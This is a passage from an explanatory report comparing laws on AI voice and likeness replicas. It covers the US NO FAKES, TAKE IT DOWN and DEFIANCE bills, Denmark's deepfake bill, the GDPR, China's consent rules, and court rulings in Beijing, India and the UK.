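The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argued in 2025 that an earlier version of the bill would let people remove lawful speech and unmask anonymous critics based on an accusation. The sponsors responded to part of this criticism in their 2026 version, which adds a counter-notice, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*. Under the penalties for false notices described in Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, someone who knowingly misrepresents a claim would owe $25,000 or the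 actual damages and legal fees, whichever is greater. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applies counts as a knowing misrepresentation.

These penalties should deter companies that send notices in bulk without reading them. They are less useful to an ordinary uploader, who would have to pay a notary and accept a lawsuit before the clip could return, while the person who complains can sign electronically without a notary. Even after a valid counter-notice, the platform would choose whether to restore the clip and would have to wait two weeks before doing so, so political satire could miss an election.

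Another objection is that people may unknowingly sign away their rights. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that EFF and Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, worry about licences hidden in terms users accept with a click. To address this, the bill requires a licence to be signed, to describe the uses specifically and to last no more than ten years.

The protection a signature requirement gives depends on what counts as a signature. In the Lovo case, Oetken accepted that a screen name on Fiverr could be a signature under New York law. That helped the actors, who wanted to enforce a promise, but the same flexibility could help an app whose users tap "I agree". The bill requires a handwritten, notarized signature from someone who disputes a takedown, but only a signature from someone who licenses their voice for ten years.

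Requiring a specific description gives stronger protection, because a term allowing "any use in any medium" should fail that requirement. But an app could specifically describe a long list of uses, and few users would read it. California's rule that a person should have a lawyer or union applies only when the description is vague, so it would not help them either. Requiring a separate consent document would address this problem more directly.

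The bill nonetheless has unusually broad backing. S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies. The technology companies may find the bill easier to support because its safe harbour covers general-purpose models.

### Explicit images

Congress has already restricted sexually explicit replicas. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

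The law covers images and video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice on its own. It punishes publishing the images but not releasing a model that can make them. Victims have to report each newly generated image separately because it is not an identical copy of an old one.

The DEFIANCE Act would also let victims sue. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, this bill would cover people who knowingly make an explicit deepfake, even if they never share it.

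### Anonymous and foreign defendants

A right against whoever publishes a replica applies regardless of which model they used or whether they removed its safeguards, but enforcing it requires finding the publisher.

The NO FAKES Act would let the person copied ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering a platform to identify an uploader. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order, so no judge would first consider whether the clip was lawful. That would make it easy for victims of impersonation to identify uploaders, but it is also why EFF fears for anonymous critics.

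The platform would not have to hand over more information than it has, which may be only a name and an email address. A careful user could give a false name and hide their IP address.

Enforcing the bill against users abroad would be harder still. The bill covers conduct that affects foreign commerce, so a US court could rule against someone in another country. But collecting the money would usually require a court in that country to enforce the judgment, which could easily cost more than $5,000.

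Takedown works better than damages in these cases, because a US platform can remove a clip without knowing who posted it. To get the clip back, an anonymous uploader would have to sign before a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a US court. Most would rather avoid this, but the requirement also burdens anonymous satirists.

If the replica or model is on a foreign site that ignores US law, the person copied could ask a search engine registered under the bill to remove links to it. This would make the file harder to find but leave it online.

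These limits favour claims against identifiable companies with money. Lovo was such a company when Lehrman and Sage sued, and it went bankrupt within about two years. In Eiswert's case, investigators could identify the defendant. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and posts the result through an anonymous foreign account is much harder to trace.

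## Consent rules in Europe and Asia

A US judgment may be of little use to someone whose voice is copied abroad, so the law where the user, platform or developer is based also matters. Denmark's government wants to give people a right resembling copyright over their voices and likenesses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already governs the use of recordings and photographs of identifiable people. China's Civil Code protects voices and likenesses directly, and Indian judges have built up similar protection case by case.

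| Law | What needs consent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Danish bill | Publishing a realistic imitation | Introduced in October 2026 |
| GDPR | Using personal data, unless another legal ground applies | In force since 2018 |
| China's Civil Code | Making, using or publishing a person's likeness, with similar rules for voices | In force since 2021 |
| Indian court orders | The uses that each order lists | Mostly interim orders for celebrities |
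| UK law | No general rule for replicas | Older laws cover some cases |

### Denmark's bill

Nine Danish parties agreed in June 2025 to protect people against digital imitations. The first planned start date was 31 March 2026. The government moved it to 1 July in a draft from October 2025, though Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) still gave the earlier date in late March. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the current bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reports that parliament still has to approve it.

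Denmark's bill protects everyone's appearance and voice, and gives artists additional protection for their performances. The Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), which Denmark sent to the European Commission in October 2025, explains how the two protections would work. The bill may differ from this draft in detail.

| | Everyone (section 73a) | Performers and artists (section 65a) |
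|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Appearance, voice, movements and other personal traits | A performance or artistic presentation |
| Who qualifies | Anyone, including foreigners | Citizens and residents of the European Economic Area |
| Money for the person copied | Compensation under general civil law | Reasonable payment for the use, plus compensation for further harm |
| Collective licensing | No | Yes |
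| How long it lasts | 50 years after the year of death | The same |

An AI imitation of an author reading her book aloud would fall under section 65a, but an imitation of her in a television interview would fall under section 73a, because she is not giving a performance.

Both sections cover only imitations realistic enough that people could confuse them with the real person. According to the ministry's draft, adding discreet fangs or elven ears might not prevent confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes could. An imitation of a voice alone can qualify if the voice is distinctive enough that people could mistake the copy for the real person.

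Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, much as under the GDPR. The publisher must prove that the person gave it. People can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal affects only future publication, and contract law still governs any deal they made.

Section 73a does not require intent. If someone had posted the fake recording of Eric Eiswert in Denmark under this law, people who shared it publicly believing it was real would also have infringed his right. They would not have faced a fine, because the section carries no criminal penalty. Denmark's existing identity theft law can punish improper deepfakes with a fine or up to six months in prison.

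Under the proposed sections, it would remain lawful to make a replica and keep it private, or to play one at a private party. The sections probably also would not cover a cloned voice used in a phone call to one victim, though fraud law could apply.

### Satire and labels

Section 73a does not apply to an imitation that is mainly satire, parody or criticism, unless it is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar exception in the October bill.

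The ministry's draft gives the example of a realistic parody in which a police chief encourages vigilante justice. Another is a well-known person who appears to urge the public to make large financial transactions. It does not matter whether the publisher knew that the imitation was misinformation. A video should make the joke clear in both picture and sound, since people often watch without sound or listen without watching.

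The Danish think tank Justitia objected that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law, so the exception could create uncertainty for satirists, according to a parliamentary question published by Folketinget, Denmark's parliament. The explanatory notes to the ministry's draft define the word as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to harm. That definition is still broad, since much political satire contains untrue statements that could harm a reputation. The requirement of a specific and serious danger narrows the rule more than the definition does.

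Labels could weaken the consent rule. The notes say that an imitation clearly marked as digital does not immediately create the confusion that section 73a requires. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act already requires people who use AI systems to disclose deepfakes. Someone who makes that disclosure could therefore avoid needing consent, even if the person depicted has refused. French criminal law has a similar gap. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), it covers AI-generated depictions of a person shared without consent only if it is neither obvious nor stated that they are artificial.

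Someone turned Stampe's profile picture into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told Politiken that she found this very intrusive, even if the video ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satire page. Under the draft, a clear enough label might make such a video lawful. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to decide.

### Platforms, tools and copies

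The main purpose of the Danish right is to get replicas removed quickly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but they must explain precisely why it is illegal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Danish proposal as a stronger legal basis for such notices. A person could state that the imitation is realistic and that they did not consent, without having to prove defamation or fraud.

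A platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from liability for the content. But the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to search all uploads for illegal material, so people have to find the replicas themselves. Danish law also determines only what is illegal in Denmark, so a platform could hide a replica from Danish users and leave it visible everywhere else.

The ministry's draft would give performers somewhat more help than private people. Copyright rules make large sharing sites responsible for what users upload, and the draft extends those rules to section 65a but not to section 73a. A private person therefore depends more on notices.

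Neither section mentions AI models. A site that hosts an adapter fine-tuned on an actor is distributing a tool rather than an imitation, though the sample pictures beside it may be imitations. A court could order the destruction of tools used primarily to make infringing copies, after considering whether that is proportionate. Such an order might cover an adapter built to copy one singer, but it would be a poor fit for Qwen3-TTS, which has many lawful uses.

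### Why copyright law?

A question in Folketinget (2025) cites the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who called deepfake bills in Denmark and the Netherlands the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, while the Danish proposal aims to stop sharing. Verfassungsblog explains that European personality rights over voice and image are mainly defensive and non-transferable. *Copyright or personality rights* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) also examines whether section 73a belongs in copyright law.

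The concern matters in practice because people can sign away a right that they can trade. The ministry's draft keeps section 73a out of collective licensing on the grounds that the traits it protects are closely tied to someone's personality. But it allows people to transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement. An actor could still face pressure to accept such an agreement as a condition of work, although she could later withdraw consent, subject to contract law.

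The ministry defends placing section 73a in copyright law by arguing that this law already governs much of the material people use to make imitations, and that the protection for performers belongs there. Moving the section to another statute would change little for a platform that receives a notice, since the Digital Services Act covers all kinds of illegal content.

### When a voice is biometric data

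The GDPR applies to recordings and photographs of a person, so it can apply before anyone publishes a replica. It covers any information about an identifiable living person, which may include a recognizable imitation. Whoever decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, needs a legal ground such as consent. Companies often rely instead on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the person's own interests.

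The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural traits and can uniquely identify them. An ordinary photograph or recording does not automatically qualify, but a face or speaker embedding is much more likely to, because software can use it to recognize the person.

Article 9 of the GDPR imposes stricter rules, often including explicit consent, on using biometric data to uniquely identify a person. A registry that compares uploads with the voices of people who have refused cloning clearly uses the data for that purpose. A cloning model may compute a similar embedding, but only to imitate the voice. A provider could therefore face stricter rules for checking whose voice a user uploaded than for copying it. The check would also process the voices of people who never enrolled in the registry and may not know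 about the upload.

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time and ask for erasure if no other legal ground remains. They can also object when a company relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, which may include cloning a voice at home and never sharing the result. It also does not protect the dead, though EU countries can add their own rules.

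### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, its developer may have to honour requests for erasure from the weights as well as from the training set. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity has to show that two risks are insignificant:

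- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model;
- that a user could obtain such data through prompts, even unintentionally.

The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Open weights allow more of these means than a hosted service does, because outsiders can inspect and retrain the model.

If this test were applied to image models, the result for each person would depend on whether the model can reproduce their face from their name. If it can, a developer would struggle to call the likeness anonymous, perhaps even after concept erasure, since fine-tuning can bring erased faces back. For someone with three pictures in the training data, the risk of extraction may be insignificant.

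The opinion is clearest about models built to copy one person. Under it, for example, a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice cannot be anonymous. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained on photographs of an actress is personal data, and uploading it publicly needs a legal ground. People could then report the adapter itself as illegal content, which the Danish sections do not clearly allow.

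A zero-shot cloning model can copy a person's voice without having trained on it. The relevant use of personal data happens later, when a user supplies the reference recording, so the user or the service is usually responsible, not the developer of the downloaded weights.

Regulators can fine a developer and, in serious cases, order it to delete a model it trained unlawfully. Such an order could end official downloads of the weights but could not delete the copies on other people's computers. The Board also expects companies that adopt another developer's model to check whether that developer trained it lawfully.

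Courts in copyright cases have since disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of its training pictures, because it did not store them. Neither court decided when a face in the weights is personal data.

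### Consent checks before publication

The EU's Court of Justice went further on platforms in its December 2025 *Russmedia* decision. On a Romanian marketplace, someone had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it soon after she complained, but other sites had copied it.

The Court held that the marketplace was a controller of the data in the advertisement. The marketplace must check whether the advertiser is the person concerned before it publishes sensitive personal data, such as information about someone's sex life. If the advertiser is someone else, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person concerned has given explicit consent or another exception applies. The marketplace could not avoid these duties by relying on the rules that protect hosts from liability.

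This is much closer to an opt-in rule than notice and takedown is. How far it extends beyond marketplaces is unsettled, and an ordinary cloned voice is not necessarily sensitive data. But the reasoning could matter for sites that publish sexual replicas or for the models that make them.

In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude pictures from photographs, to stop processing Italian users' data. The company was based in the British Virgin Islands, so enforcing the order posed the same difficulty as enforcing a US judgment against a foreign defendant.

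### Separate consent in China

Article 1019 of China's Civil Code generally forbids making, using or publishing someone's likeness without their consent, and specifically mentions forging it with information technology. Article 1023 applies the rules on likeness to voices where they fit. Because the Code covers making a likeness, it can apply to a replica that its maker never shares, though people rarely discover such replicas. The Danish bill and the NO FAKES Act would not cover them.

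The Code makes exceptions for uses such as news reporting and necessary teaching or research. If the terms of a likeness licence are unclear, courts must interpret them in favour of the person depicted. Close relatives can sue over misuse after the person's death.

Article 14 of China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, requires providers that offer editing of faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. This consent must be specific to the use and cannot be bundled into general terms of service. Providers must also verify their users' real identities, which should make wrongdoers easier to trace than if they had given only an email address.

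The user has to obtain the consent. Article 14 requires the provider only to prompt the user to do so, so a tick box would probably satisfy it.

The duty also covers companies that supply the technology behind such services. Alibaba would therefore have to consider it when offering voice cloning as a hosted service in China. Someone who downloads Qwen3-TTS can run it without being prompted to get consent. That user still needs consent under the Civil Code, but nobody checks whether they have it.

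### The Beijing voice ruling

The Beijing Internet Court applied these principles in April 2024, in a case brought by a voice actor surnamed Yin. She had found videos that used a synthetic version of her voice and traced it to a text-to-speech app.

Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave the recordings to a software company and allowed it to use and modify them. The software company turned Yin's voice into a text-to-speech product, which reached the app through other businesses. The media company argued that its rights in the recordings covered this use.

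The court disagreed, holding that protection extends to a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it to a particular person through its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. Owning the copyright in a recording does not include permission to build an AI version of the speaker's voice, and Yin had never given that permission.

The court ordered the media and software companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The app's operator had to apologize but owed no damages, because the court found it was not at fault. The court also found two intermediaries not at fault.

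Yin's position resembled that of the voice actors suing Lovo. Because she had a right in the voice itself, she did not have to fit her claim into copyright or trademark law. But the companies that had to pay had prepared her recordings and trained a product on them. The ruling does not decide whether a developer is liable when a stranger gives its general cloning model a recording of Yin.

### Court orders in India

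India has no statute devoted to personality rights, so judges draw on privacy, performers' rights and the law of passing off, which prohibits misleading customers about who is behind a product. In September 2023, the Delhi High Court barred a group of defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including with AI.

The singer Arijit Singh won a similar order from the Bombay High Court in July 2024. He had complained about AI tools that generated recordings in his voice, and about merchandise and websites using his name. Justice R. I. Chagla held that offering tools that convert any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's personality rights. The order barred the defendants from using Singh's voice, singing style and likeness, and required the removal of infringing material.

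In September 2025, the same court protected the singer Asha Bhosle against companies offering AI versions of her voice. These orders apply to toolmakers more directly than the Danish proposal does. They can require a service to withdraw a named singer's voice and require platforms and sellers to remove specific listings.

The court's reasoning about tools applies to a website with a button for Singh's voice, or to an adapter trained on his songs. Read literally, it might also cover a general model such as Qwen3-TTS, which can imitate any celebrity from a short recording. But the case concerned services that offered his voice, and the court did not consider whether an open-weight developer must prevent every possible misuse.

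Courts can grant interim orders quickly, sometimes before the defendants have presented their case. That helps when a fake song is spreading, but it leaves the law less settled than a judgment after trial would. The orders also depend heavily on the claimant's fame. A school principal in Eiswert's position could rely on privacy or defamation, but would have a weaker claim that somebody had exploited his fame.

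### The United Kingdom

English law has no general right to control one's image or voice. In 2015, the Court of Appeal upheld the singer Rihanna's win against the retailer Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt bearing her photograph. Her claim was for passing off and succeeded because customers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. A clearly labelled clone might not mislead anyone in that way.

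In the UK, performers can control recordings of their performances, but generally not new recordings that imitate them. Other people may have claims for defamation, harassment or misuse of private information. The UK's version of the GDPR also applies to recordings and photographs of them. Since 2025, legislation has made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if nobody publishes it.

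In December 2024, the UK government opened a consultation on copyright and AI, asking whether existing law gives people enough control over digital replicas. The government raised the possibility of a personality right but did not propose one. Without such a right, an actor whose voice appears in a labelled, inoffensive replica has to find an older law that applies, and none of those laws requires the developer of an open-weight cloning model to ask for her consent.
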